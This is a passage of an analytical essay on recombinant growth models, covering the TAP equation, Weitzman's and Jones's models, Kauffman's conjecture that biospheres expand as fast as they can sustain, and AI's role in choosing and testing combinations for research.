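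Park, Leahey and Funk reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics used worse data. The critics' database had almost three times as many works without references as their own, partly because it included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Park and colleagues' main database also contained 48 of the 100 papers that the critics checked. It had correct references for 45 of them, and Park and colleagues had excluded the other three from their study.

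More importantly, they answer that the decline remains when they leave out all works without references. With those works excluded, the average paper in the critics' own database fell by about 16 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. In another test, which adjusted for missing references and changing citation habits, the index for papers fell by 0.082. They compare this with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

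The adjusted decline is, however, much smaller than the one reported in the 2023 paper, which was from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. So the critics seem to be wrong that the decline is only an artefact, but much of the decline first reported came from how people cite and how databases record citations.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. Some of them compare texts, products, music or paintings instead of using citations. Exceptions include rebounds in some fields, and Park and colleagues mention studies that found rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI. The list is useful, but all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also co-wrote this one, and studies that use the same databases are not independent confirmations.

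Falling disruptiveness is weaker evidence against combinatorial growth than falling research productivity. When an invention combines two known parts, later inventors may cite both it and the patents on its parts, which lowers its disruptiveness score. A rise in successful combinations could therefore reduce average disruptiveness even if new inventions were no harder to find.

### What conflicts with the explosive models

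Research effort doesn't appear in the TAP equation, so λ is 0 when the equation is written as an idea production function. When the stock is large, φ is 2 if only pairs can succeed and 4 if combinations can have up to four parts. Estimates of φ from chips and from the whole economy are both below 1.

The version of the model by Koppl and colleagues equates the number of goods with productivity, and it predicts much faster growth than the US has had. In the model, if the number of goods triples, the number of possible sets of four rises roughly 80-fold, and so does the number of new goods per year. When US productivity tripled, the amount it gained per year less than doubled, and that took 23 times as much research.

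This evidence contradicts the assumption that a fixed share of combinations yields new items in every period, each worth as much as earlier ones. It does not show that combinations are running out. Limited testing capacity explains part of the mismatch, and several economic models build on such limits. But a workshop with a fixed testing capacity and a constant success rate has a φ of 0, since its stock grows linearly, and the estimate for the whole economy is well below 0. Unless duplication or poor incentives explain the difference, tests must have become more expensive or less likely to succeed, or each success must now add less to output.

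Growth can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if research effort grows fast enough. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a forum post, argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that growth has accelerated over the long run. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because better technology supports more people and therefore more inventors. By the estimates for the US economy, growth would accelerate only if research effort rose by more than 3.1 percent for every 1 percent of technical progress. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent of progress, and growth slowed. The same condition would apply if AI systems did the research.

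## How an exploding number of combinations can give only steady growth

Economists knew long before the TAP equation that possible combinations multiply much faster than any economy grows. Martin Weitzman's model reconciles the two by limiting how many combinations people can afford to develop. In Charles Jones's model, better combinations instead become harder and harder to find.

### Weitzman's plant breeders

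Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Breeders can then cross each successful new variety with others. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his model. In each period, researchers work only on the pairs of ideas that have just become possible. If there are H new pairs and research gets a share s of output Y, each pair has a budget of sY/H. The chance that a pair becomes a useful idea, π, is zero without money and rises with the budget, usually with diminishing returns. The number of new ideas per period is

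H × π(sY/H).

When there are few ideas, the number of possible pairs limits progress. Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1 percent of pairs are useful. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more. After six rounds, there are 153 million untried pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

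At that stage, extra pairs no longer produce more new ideas. Suppose the research budget is 1,000 units, and each unit spent on a pair adds one percentage point to its chance of success. With 10,000 pairs, each gets a tenth of a unit and has a 0.1 percent chance, so researchers get ten new ideas. With a million pairs, each gets a thousandth of a unit and has a 0.001 percent chance, so the total is still ten. The number of pairs cancels out, so the number of new ideas depends only on spending.

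Growth is then exponential because ideas raise output and a fixed share of output pays for research. An economy with twice as many ideas and twice as much capital produces twice as much and finds twice as many new ideas per year. The growth rate depends on the shares of output the economy spends on research and capital and on the cost of a successful idea, but no longer on whether researchers combine ideas in pairs or in triples.

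Weitzman assumed that a society spends a constant share of its income on research. Tsur and Zemel let the society choose the best share and found that it becomes constant in the long run, provided investment pays well enough and the society starts with enough capital. Otherwise the society eventually stagnates. Their formula implies that an economy growing by 2 percent a year, with an interest rate of 5 percent and a third of income going to capital, should spend about 27 percent of its income on research. The United States spends roughly 3.5 percent, so either it spends far too little or much useful knowledge comes from outside formal research.

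A bigger problem is that the model predicts constant research productivity. Wages rise with output, so a fixed share of output always pays for the same number of researchers, and in the long run of Weitzman's model those researchers keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. In the idea production function this means φ equals 1, whereas Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply about −2.1. The prediction depends on the cost of a successful idea levelling off. Clancy notes that Weitzman also considered other cases, in which growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite if they become easier to combine.

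### Capping the number of tests

The TAP equation assumes that people try a constant share of all combinations, while Weitzman's model limits how many they can test. The table shows the effect of this limit on Clancy's example, with fractions of an idea rounded down. People test each pair only once, and 1 percent of tests succeed.

| Period | Items, no limit | Items, at most 10,000 tests per period | Items, at most 50 tests per item per period |
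|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| 4 | 596 | 409 | 469 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 609 | 1,054 |
| 8 | about 12 billion | 809 | 2,371 |

For the first two periods there are too few pairs for either limit to matter, so the three histories are identical. After that, a fixed capacity adds 100 items per period, which is linear growth. A capacity that rises in proportion to the stock gives exponential growth of 50 percent per period. By period 8, people in that economy have tested only about 8 percent of the possible pairs, and the share keeps falling. Letting them combine three or more items would give them more candidates to test but no more capacity to test them, so growth would speed up only if larger combinations succeeded more often than pairs.

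A cap on testing prevents a blow-up only if it rises slowly enough as the stock grows. If testing capacity grew with the 1.5th power of the stock, for example because machines took over more and more of the testing, growth would be hyperbolic again.

Extinction also matters more when testing is limited. With 10,000 tests per period and an extinction rate of 5 percent, the stock settles at 2,000 items, where people gain 100 items and lose 100 each period. Unlike the balance in the TAP equation, this one is stable, because a larger stock loses more items per period without gaining more.

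Testing each pair only once can stop growth even without a cap. If the example started with 40 items instead of 100, the 780 pairs would yield about eight new items, which would create too few new pairs to sustain growth. The stock would level off at about 55. With a success rate of 1 percent, growth explodes only if the stock starts with at least about 51 items. The TAP equation has no such threshold when nothing goes extinct, because people can retry the same pairs until one succeeds.

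### When only the best recipe counts

The TAP equation also counts every success equally. Clancy points out that this is odd for the light bulb, which was valuable because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) therefore gives each combination a randomly drawn productivity and assumes that people use only the best one. He calls the items ingredients and the combinations recipes, and n ingredients form 2ⁿ recipes.

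After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in K, because each recipe is equally likely to be the best. This holds for any continuous distribution of productivity. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly the chance of very high values falls.

In a thin-tailed distribution, very high values are extremely rare. In the exponential distribution, for example, the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e⁻ˣ. The best of K recipes typically has a productivity close to the value that one recipe in K exceeds, which is ln K, the natural logarithm of K. Ten ingredients form 1,024 recipes, the best of which typically has a productivity of about 6.9. Twenty ingredients form 1,048,576 recipes, about a thousand times as many, but the best productivity only doubles, to about 13.9. Since ln(2ⁿ) is about 0.69n, each new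 ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only about 0.69 to the best productivity.

Very high values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a thin-tailed one. The usual example is the Pareto distribution. In one version of it, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². If the values of K recipes are drawn from that version, the best value is typically close to the square root of K.

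| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, thin tail | Best recipe, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 27.7 | about 1 million |

With a thin tail, the best productivity is proportional to the number of ingredients, n, so it grows exponentially, say by 2 percent a year, only if n grows at the same rate. If researchers added ten ingredients every year, productivity would rise by 6.9 units a year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

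In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because population growth supplies more researchers. In the simplest version, each researcher adds a constant number of ingredients per year, so if the population grows by 1 percent a year, productivity eventually grows at the same rate. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best productivity rises only as the square root of the number of ingredients, so the same population growth raises productivity by half a percent a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, productivity growth would fade towards zero.

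With the heavy tail, the same growth in ingredients makes productivity grow explosively. At 1 percent a year, the number of ingredients doubles about every 70 years. If there were ten ingredients at the start, productivity would rise 32-fold in the first 70 years and about a thousandfold in the next 70. Productivity would still be finite at every date, because the number of ingredients would be finite.

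Not every thin tail gives steady growth. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, has a thinner tail than the Pareto distribution but still makes the growth rate rise without limit. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has such a thin tail that productivity rises only linearly.

Even a suitable thin tail wouldn't by itself stop the blow-up in the TAP equation. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients depends on the number of researchers, not on how many recipes succeed. In the TAP equation, successful combinations become new items, so n would still blow up, and so would the best productivity, which is proportional to n.

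If a combination became a new item only when it beat every earlier one, each new item would double the number of possible combinations but lead to only ln 2, or about 0.69, further items on average. Because this is less than one, the process would eventually die out. If the same ingredients served two separate purposes, each with its own best combination, each item would lead to about 1.39 others on average. The stock would then grow exponentially but not hyperbolically, because that average stays the same as the stock grows.

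### Can anyone test that many recipes?

Weitzman dropped the assumption that people can evaluate every combination, but Jones keeps it. With 266 ingredients, there are already about 10⁸⁰ recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Jones replies that people can dismiss most recipes immediately. He cites the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and he compares inventors to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining billions of positions. Only recipes that set records need careful study, and in the simplest version of his model each researcher finds a constant number of these per year. He also suggests that research teams may have grown because recipes have become harder to evaluate.

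The chess comparison doesn't fit the model well. Grandmasters can ignore most moves because positions resemble others they have seen. In Jones's model, each recipe's productivity is independent of the others, so knowing that chicken ice cream is bad doesn't help predict whether turkey ice cream is. In *Recombinant Search*, Bardhi and Callander model ideas whose results are related, so researchers can learn about untried ideas from tried ones. But a good prediction may require looking at every idea explored so far. Jones leaves related recipes to later work but expects his results to hold if the resemblance fades quickly. If it doesn't, 2ⁿ overstates the number of independent chances, since adding vanilla to a thousand bad recipes is unlikely to give a thousand independent chances of a good one.

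Clancy notes that Jones's model no longer gives steady growth if every test costs money. An economy can increase its testing exponentially, but with a thin tail, steady growth requires the number of tests to rise much faster. The next table uses the same thin and heavy tails as before.

| Number of recipes tested so far | Best recipe, thin tail | Best recipe, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Grows linearly | grows as the logarithm of time | grows as the square root of time |
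| Grows exponentially | grows linearly | grows exponentially |
| 2ⁿ, with n growing exponentially | grows exponentially | grows faster than exponentially |

Two models produce steady exponential growth, Jones's and a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum. Kortum's model combines a heavy tail with an exponentially growing number of tests. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, researchers can sort through combinations at first but get worse at it as the number of combinations rises, and growth slows but never stops.

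### Specialists and interdependent parts

Testing capacity also depends on how much each person knows. Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, which makes each person less able to innovate alone. Jones found in patent records that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

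If each person can master only a fixed number of items, specialists understand a smaller share of the possible pairs as the number of items grows. Suppose each person can master ten. In a society with 100 items and ten specialists in separate fields, each specialist understands both parts of 45 pairs. Together they cover 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 9 percent. With 1,000 items and 100 specialists, the share falls below 1 percent. Teams can test the other pairs, but each test then takes more people.

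The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that other causes, such as wasteful research institutions, could also explain why research effort has outpaced progress. The trends in age and teamwork are more specific evidence for the burden of knowledge, though longer training could partly reflect competition for jobs.

If a product's parts depend on one another, even someone who understands them all may struggle to improve it. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a designer who changes one part at a time. Each change gives new random costs to that part and those that depend on it, d parts in all. The designer keeps the change only if the total cost of those d parts falls.

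Suppose every part's new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If d is 1, halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt will improve on it. If d is 3, all three new costs have to be low at once, so halving their total cuts the chance to an eighth. In the long run, cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d, so each halving of cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1 and eight times as many when d is 3. With d at 3, doubling the number of attempts lowers the cost by about 20 percent. Industrial costs are often reported to fall by about the same percentage each time total production doubles.

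The total number of parts affects how long it takes to reach this trend but not the trend itself. A single hard-to-improve part can become a bottleneck that makes up most of the product's cost. The cost then barely falls for a long time, until a lucky change cuts it sharply. So a plateau followed by a jump can also occur without any growth in the number of combinations.

In Jones's terms, this model has a heavy tail if productivity means output per dollar, because productivity becomes enormous as cost approaches zero. Costs therefore fall at a steady percentage rate if the number of attempts grows exponentially. A lower limit on cost, such as the price of raw materials, would end this decline.

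### Which data would tell the models apart

A record of steady growth fits both Weitzman's and Jones's models, so it can't be used to tell which is right. A complete record of tests, including failures, would be more useful, because it would show how the best result improves as the number of tests rises. Going from a thousand tests to a million would double the best result with the exponential tail above, but raise it 32-fold with the heavy tail. Drug companies may have suitable records, since they sometimes screen millions of molecules. It would matter whether results were measured as productivity or its logarithm, however, because if the logarithm has an exponential tail, productivity itself has a Pareto tail.

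Without such records, Charles Jones uses patents. In Kortum's model, a new record improves on the old one by a constant percentage on average, so a constant number of patents per year can sustain exponential growth. In Jones's model, which has a thin tail, the improvements shrink in percentage terms, so the number of patents has to rise. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but 186,000 in 2019. A measure of breakthrough patents based on their text also rose more than 20-fold over the 20th century, although it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. Jones thinks these increases favour his model but acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents.

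The gap between the best recipe and the second best is evidence against the thin, exponential tail. With that tail, the average gap is always one unit, which is about 14 percent of the best productivity with ten ingredients but only 7 percent with twenty. Differences between firms, and the profit margins that depend on them, should therefore have shrunk towards zero. Jones acknowledges that they haven't and says his model needs a separate explanation for them. With a Pareto tail, the gap stays the same in percentage terms.

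We could tell whether Weitzman's limit applies if we knew what share of the possible combinations people have tested. If they have tested nearly all, a larger research budget would produce few extra ideas. If they have tested only a tiny share, doubling the budget should roughly double the number of new ideas, unless the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

Ingredients are easier to count, at least for drugs. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent combined known groups in a new way and 13 percent contained a new group. New groups also became rarer over time. If other fields follow this pattern, that is a problem for Jones's model, which needs the number of ingredients to keep growing exponentially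 when the tail is thin. But he counts only ingredients whose recipes people have evaluated, so the number could keep growing for a while as researchers work through known groups.

In Teng's model, firms that know more groups find new combinations more easily, and recombination sustains growth even as new groups become rare. Without recombination, growth would at first fall by 80 percent and eventually reach zero. These figures depend on the model and on one class of drugs. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the wider empirical support for the recombination view as limited and often inconclusive.

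## Kauffman's conjecture that economies and biospheres expand as fast as they can sustain

In Weitzman's model, growth is limited by what people can afford to test. Kauffman proposed a different limit, beyond which new things arrive so fast that they may wreck the system producing them. He conjectured that biospheres, and perhaps economies, run close to this limit. In *The Nonergodic Universe* he wrote that any biosphere expands its adjacent possible, on average, as rapidly as it can. In *What's Your Law?*, Kauffman (2004) reworded this to say that the biosphere advances into the adjacent possible at the maximum rate it can sustain, and said he was "very unsure" about it.

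The two versions differ slightly. Suppose v new species arrive each year and the disruption they cause wipes out v²/100 others. At 50 arrivals a year, 25 species die out and diversity grows by 25, the maximum. At 99 arrivals, diversity grows by only about one species a year, but the biosphere enters the adjacent possible almost twice as fast. "As fast as it can" could refer to either rate. In a third version, which *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011) quotes from the opening of *Investigations*, the biosphere maximizes the growth in the diversity of organisms and their ways of making a living.

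### How novelty could destroy its source

Kauffman's reasoning starts with chemistry. Molecules in the adjacent possible don't exist yet, so the reactions that would make them can run only forwards. A mixture left alone therefore tends to drift into the adjacent possible. Most such reactions are very slow without a catalyst, such as a protein.

Suppose a new molecule enters a cell that contains 1,000 kinds of small molecule and 100,000 kinds of protein. It could react with any of the small molecules, and any of the proteins might catalyse the reaction, so there are 100 million possible combinations. Kauffman puts the chance that each one works at about one in a billion, so the new molecule sets off 0.1 new reactions on average, and the chain soon dies out. He calls such a cell subcritical. With ten times as many kinds of both small molecules and proteins, the cell would be supracritical.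 Each new molecule would set off ten reactions on average, and their products would set off many more, which would soon poison the cell.

Kauffman imagines putting two of every species in a blender. The mixture would be far above the threshold, so he concludes that life survives partly because cells keep their contents apart. A community of microbes might hover near the threshold. Mutation and immigration would add new molecules until some of them killed off species, and losing those species would bring the community back below the threshold.

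In *Candidate Laws for the Coconstruction of a Biosphere*, the next chapter of *Investigations*, Kauffman makes this the last of four candidate laws for biospheres. He hopes it will become a fourth law of thermodynamics. Under the second law, disorder tends to increase in an isolated system, but the law doesn't specify how fast living things that feed on sunlight will build up order. Kauffman admits he doesn't know what form the new law would take.

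### The limit from mutation

Kauffman also relies on a limit that the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster called the error catastrophe. Selection can preserve a successful genome only if enough of its copies are accurate. Suppose the fittest virus in a population has 10,000 genetic letters and makes twice as many copies as its mutants. It keeps its lead only if more than half of its copies are error-free, so the error rate must stay below about one per 14,400 letters, or 0.7 per genome. Above that rate, the population loses the successful genome faster than selection can restore it. Kauffman generalises this to the whole biosphere, where selection must have time to remove the failures before too many new variants arrive.

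Viruses do mutate close to this limit, but, as Kauffman acknowledges, bacteria stay far below it for reasons nobody knows. The geneticist John Drake estimated in 1991 that microbes with DNA genomes average about 0.003 mutations per copy, some 200 times below the limit in the example. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with gut bacteria, several populations evolved much higher mutation rates and survived for many thousands of generations. So bacteria seem able to sustain far more mutation than they usually have, at least in a laboratory, and the error catastrophe can't be used to show that life runs at its maximum pace. The conjecture could still be true, because most mutations that matter are harmful, and the mutation rate that produces the most useful novelty may be well below the one that causes collapse.

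### Does profit set the right pace?

In the economy, Kauffman argues, firms introduce innovations because they expect to profit from them. If products became obsolete too quickly for anyone to earn a living from them, innovators would go broke and innovation would slow. He concludes that people enter the technological adjacent possible only as fast as they can make a living by doing so.

This gives a reason why innovation might slow before it ruins the innovators, but not why it should reach the fastest pace society could sustain. A firm may shelve an invention that society could easily absorb, because rivals would copy it. It may also profit from an invention whose damage falls on others. Kauffman's later work fits poorly with the idea of a self-regulating economy. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues warn that if the equation describes humanity's effect on the environment,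 people could die out within decades.

### What would count as a test?

Testing the conjecture requires a measure of the sustainable pace that doesn't depend on the observed pace. Otherwise any history fits, because one can always attribute a slow period to a low sustainable pace.

Kauffman designed an experiment to test this. He and a colleague planned to put together more and more species of moss, expose them to various gases, and measure how many kinds of gas the mosses gave off. A sudden jump in the number would reveal the threshold, and they could then check whether natural communities lie near it. They did not run the experiment, which he suggests would also work with microbes. It could count against his conjecture, since natural communities might be far below the threshold, but a positive result would support only the chemical part of the argument.

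Kauffman expects interactions among species to cause many small extinctions and a few large ones, so he claims only that the biosphere expands on average over long periods. Mass extinctions therefore don't refute the conjecture as he states it. But he doesn't say how long those periods are, so a setback of any length could count as a temporary exception.

Long stagnations are harder for the conjecture to explain. Life changed so little between roughly 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago that geologists call the period the "boring billion", and early humans made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years. A defender could reply that nothing faster was sustainable. One could check this for the boring billion by estimating how much complex life its low oxygen levels could have supported, but it is hard to think of a comparable measure for the handaxes.

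Suppressed inventions refute the conjecture for a society when a similar society used the same inventions without harm. North Korea could have grown much faster after the 1950s, since South Korea did so for decades without collapsing. Kauffman could limit the conjecture to the world average, but there is only one world economy, so nobody can compare it with another. Economists also often find, as in Tsur and Zemel's model, that countries could gain by spending much more on research. This suggests that even rich economies aren't growing as fast as they can sustain.

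Kauffman also mentions evidence from the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who calculated the energy density at which carbon and the other main elements of life form the largest share of bonds that can extend a molecule. It was close to the average energy density of the biosphere. Kauffman advises caution about this result. Even if it is right, it shows only that conditions on Earth favour a variety of molecules, not how fast life has used them.

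### A different fourth law

In *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work*, Kauffman (2022) tried to state a fourth law mathematically, but he dropped the claim about a maximum pace. The new law is that the number of possible things tends to grow faster than the number of actual ones. He calculates the possible things using the TAP equation with a success coefficient of 1, and the actual things using a smaller coefficient. Starting from two items, four steps produce about 10³⁸ items with a coefficient of 1 and 2.04 with a coefficient of 0.01. This gap follows from the choice of coefficients, so it isn't evidence about the world.

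Kauffman's evidence from nature is that about 10²⁶⁰⁰ proteins 2,000 amino acids long are possible, while life may have tried only 10⁶⁰ proteins. That share would be tiny however fast or slowly life had evolved, so it doesn't test his conjecture. Kauffman also concludes that entropy, the physical measure of disorder, has decreased and that the second law of thermodynamics therefore fails. But the law allows order to increase on Earth because Earth isn't isolated. It receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, which exports far more entropy than life removes. Increasing the number of possible proteins also doesn't change the entropy of existing matter.

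He acknowledges that items in the TAP equation don't interact, whereas real species and goods create niches for one another and drive one another extinct. This is a serious gap for the original conjecture, because the proposed limit on the pace of expansion comes from such interactions.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

Kauffman's other claim is that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. In 2012 he argued with the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and the biologist Maël Montévil that no law would allow someone to deduce the course of the biosphere's evolution. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman contrasts this with physics since Newton. Physicists first list the variables, such as positions and velocities, and then calculate how they change, but Kauffman thinks that making such a list is impossible in biology.

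His favourite example is the screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a pole, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for a share of the catch. The list has no obvious end, and no rule produces the next use from the earlier ones. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce from this that its sharp corners can crack coconuts. Evolution also finds new uses for old parts. A protein that binds another molecule may later become useful for bearing a load.

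In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argued that no mathematics based on sets can be used to deduce how life will evolve. In mathematics, two sets are the same if they have the same members. Nobody can list all the uses of even one object, so they reasoned that uses don't form a set.

*The Persistently Innovative Econosphere* applies the idea to a theory by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, in which people agree at the start on a price for every good, at every future date and in every circumstance. Such an agreement requires a complete list of future goods. Kauffman therefore considers the theory fundamentally flawed, although he accepts it as a rough account of how prices settle over short periods. In *Economics for a Creative World*, Kauffman, Felin and Longo conclude that the economy, too, has no entailing laws.

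One objection is that physics already provides the list of possible futures, since each is some arrangement of particles. Kauffman replies that we couldn't tell from such a list which arrangements are wings or ears. This is a good argument that no one could use the list, but it doesn't show that the laws of physics leave the outcome open, because a process can follow fixed laws and still be far too complicated to calculate.

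Listing uses is also easier than the screwdriver example suggests. A simple program could print every text of up to 1,000 characters, and the output would include a short description of nearly every use anyone will ever think of. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there would be about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts, nearly all of them nonsense, so the difficulty is in recognising the good ideas.

The argument about sets is the weakest part. Mathematicians often reason about sets that nobody can list, such as the real numbers. Kauffman and Roli could answer that the real numbers have an exact definition, while "uses of a screwdriver" doesn't. But then the problem is the vague definition, and a modeller could choose a narrower one. Researchers do this when they predict new pairs of patent codes, although they miss functions that have no code yet.

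In *Creative Evolution in Economics*, Devereaux looks for the limit in logic instead. People who search perfectly rationally within a fixed world would eventually use up its opportunities. To get beyond that world, they have to act on a belief they can't prove from within it. This describes some inventors well, but it doesn't help estimate how many inventions to expect.

### Counting without naming

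The TAP equation gives a number, even though Kauffman says that nobody can specify what it counts. These positions can be consistent, just as a statistician can forecast the number of births next year without knowing any of the babies' names. In *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), Kauffman and Roli combine them by arguing that the emergence of life should be expected, but that no law entails its later course.

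Statisticians can estimate how often unknown kinds of things will turn up. If a biologist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet caught is about 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It works because biologists know what counts as a species and the next catch resembles the earlier ones. The TAP equation lacks both advantages, because its items have no fixed definition and its success coefficients rarely come from observed attempts.

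In *Biocosmology* (2022), Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues propose a new field, biocosmology, that joins biology to the study of the universe, and they ask whether life adds significantly to the number of states the universe could be in. They rely heavily on counting possibilities without naming them. They accept that they can count the physical states of proteins but not their possible functions, so they count only what arises by combining existing things and treat the result as a lower limit. They disagree among themselves about whether biology is underivable in principle or only in practice, but say that their result doesn't depend on the answer.

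A simulation of the TAP equation starts with six items, the main chemical elements of life, and covers the period from 3.7 to 3.5 billion years ago in steps of about 100,000 years.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Ways to put single-celled life on every planet in the observable universe | about 10^(10³⁵) |
| States of the observable universe without life | about e^(10¹²⁴) |
| TAP equation, two steps before the end | about 140,000 |
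| TAP equation, one step before the end | about 10²⁴⁰ |
| TAP equation, last step | about 10^(10²³⁷) |

The first row, which assumes ten million species per planet, stays far below the second. The TAP equation's value exceeds the second row only in the last step, so stopping 100,000 years earlier would have reversed the conclusion. The run ends at that step because the numbers became too large for the computer, and Cortês and colleagues calculated the final value from the formula. With their settings, the explosion comes after roughly 950 steps, or about 95 million years. Running the full 200 million years would have added about a thousand more levels of exponents.

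The result isn't a reliable lower limit either. The equation makes the count too high because it counts repeats of the same combination as new items and includes combinations without regard to whether they are chemically possible or whether there is enough matter to make them. It also leaves out new uses for existing things, such as the tractor engine that became a chassis, which lowers the count. Cortês and colleagues warn that other settings give much larger or smaller numbers and that "entropy" and "states" are partly metaphors here. They still speculate that the emergence of life might have caused dark energy, the unexplained energy speeding up the expansion of the universe, but they call the idea outrageous and point out that dark energy was already having effects before the Earth formed.

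Counting possibilities without naming them is sound when the unit is clear and the rate comes from observation, as with butterflies. It helps less in testing whether an economy expands as fast as it can, because that depends on what people could have invented but didn't. With microbes, an experimenter can add species until the community breaks down, without first listing the possibilities.

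## AI as a searcher and tester of combinations

In the models so far, people or random draws pick the combinations, and people test them. AI systems now do some of the picking and some of the testing. The effect on growth depends on whether AI changes the stock of items a researcher can reach, the choice of what to try, or the capacity to test it.

Suppose a workshop tests 1,000 combinations a day and one in 1,000 succeeds, so it gets one new item a day. If AI gives it ten times as many parts of the same quality, it still gets about one, because it already had more combinations than it could test. It gets ten if AI improves its choices so that one test in 100 succeeds, or if AI lets it run 10,000 tests a day at the old success rate.

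Better choices of what to test can raise output to at most 1,000 items a day, when every test succeeds, while adding testing capacity has no such limit. Better choices can therefore produce a very large jump in output, but they can't keep growth accelerating on their own.

### Needles in haystacks

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl made the first formal argument of this kind in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018). In their model, society has A items of knowledge, but each researcher can reach only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. Those items can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. The number of new ideas a researcher finds is proportional to

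(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly discoveries increase with the number of combinations. If θ is 1, discoveries are proportional to combinations, as in the TAP equation. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches ln Z, so doubling the number of combinations adds only a fixed number of discoveries.

AI can raise φ by helping researchers find and understand more of what others know. It can raise θ by predicting which combinations will work. With 10,000 items of knowledge, the formula gives these values:

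| φ | Items within reach | Value if θ = 0 | Value if θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 69 | 620 |
| 0.6 | 251 | 174 | about 121,000 |

Wider reach helps only moderately when researchers are bad at sorting through combinations, but enormously when they are even slightly better at it. If θ stayed above zero forever, the model would blow up. Long-run growth is steady only because θ falls to zero as combinations multiply, which reduces the model to the idea production function, with φ as the exponent on existing technology. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and they don't duplicate each other's work, technology grows by 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5 and by 2.5 percent when it is 0.6.

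The model fits poorly with the evidence on research productivity. A negative φ would mean that each researcher can reach less than one item, yet Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a φ of about −2.1. Raising φ to zero would require assuming that a 23-fold increase in research effort less than doubled progress. The model also doesn't account separately for the cost of testing, so it can't show what happens when ideas become easy to generate but experiments stay expensive.

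Later models by the same economists include that cost. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a firm tests candidates one at a time, starting with those that a predictive model ranks highest. Better predictions rank likely successes higher, so the firm finds one sooner. It stops when the next candidate's chance of success no longer justifies the cost of testing it. The gains from better predictions can be lost if firms don't also invest in testing capacity.

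Agrawal, McHale and Oettl point out in *Superhuman science* that better prediction doesn't always increase the demand for tests. It can do so when random testing is unprofitable. Suppose a firm has 1,000 candidate molecules, ten of which work, and each test costs $1,000. If a success is worth $50,000, a random test returns only $500 on average, so the firm tests nothing. If an AI system then picks out 50 molecules that include eight of the ten good ones, testing those pays well, and demand rises from zero to 50 tests.

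If a success is worth $200,000 instead, the firm would test all 1,000 molecules without AI. With AI, it tests the 50 and stops, because only two of the other 950 work. Its profit rises from $1 million to $1.55 million, but it makes eight discoveries instead of ten. Whether technology advances faster depends on what the firm does with the money it saved.

### When AI shortens the leap

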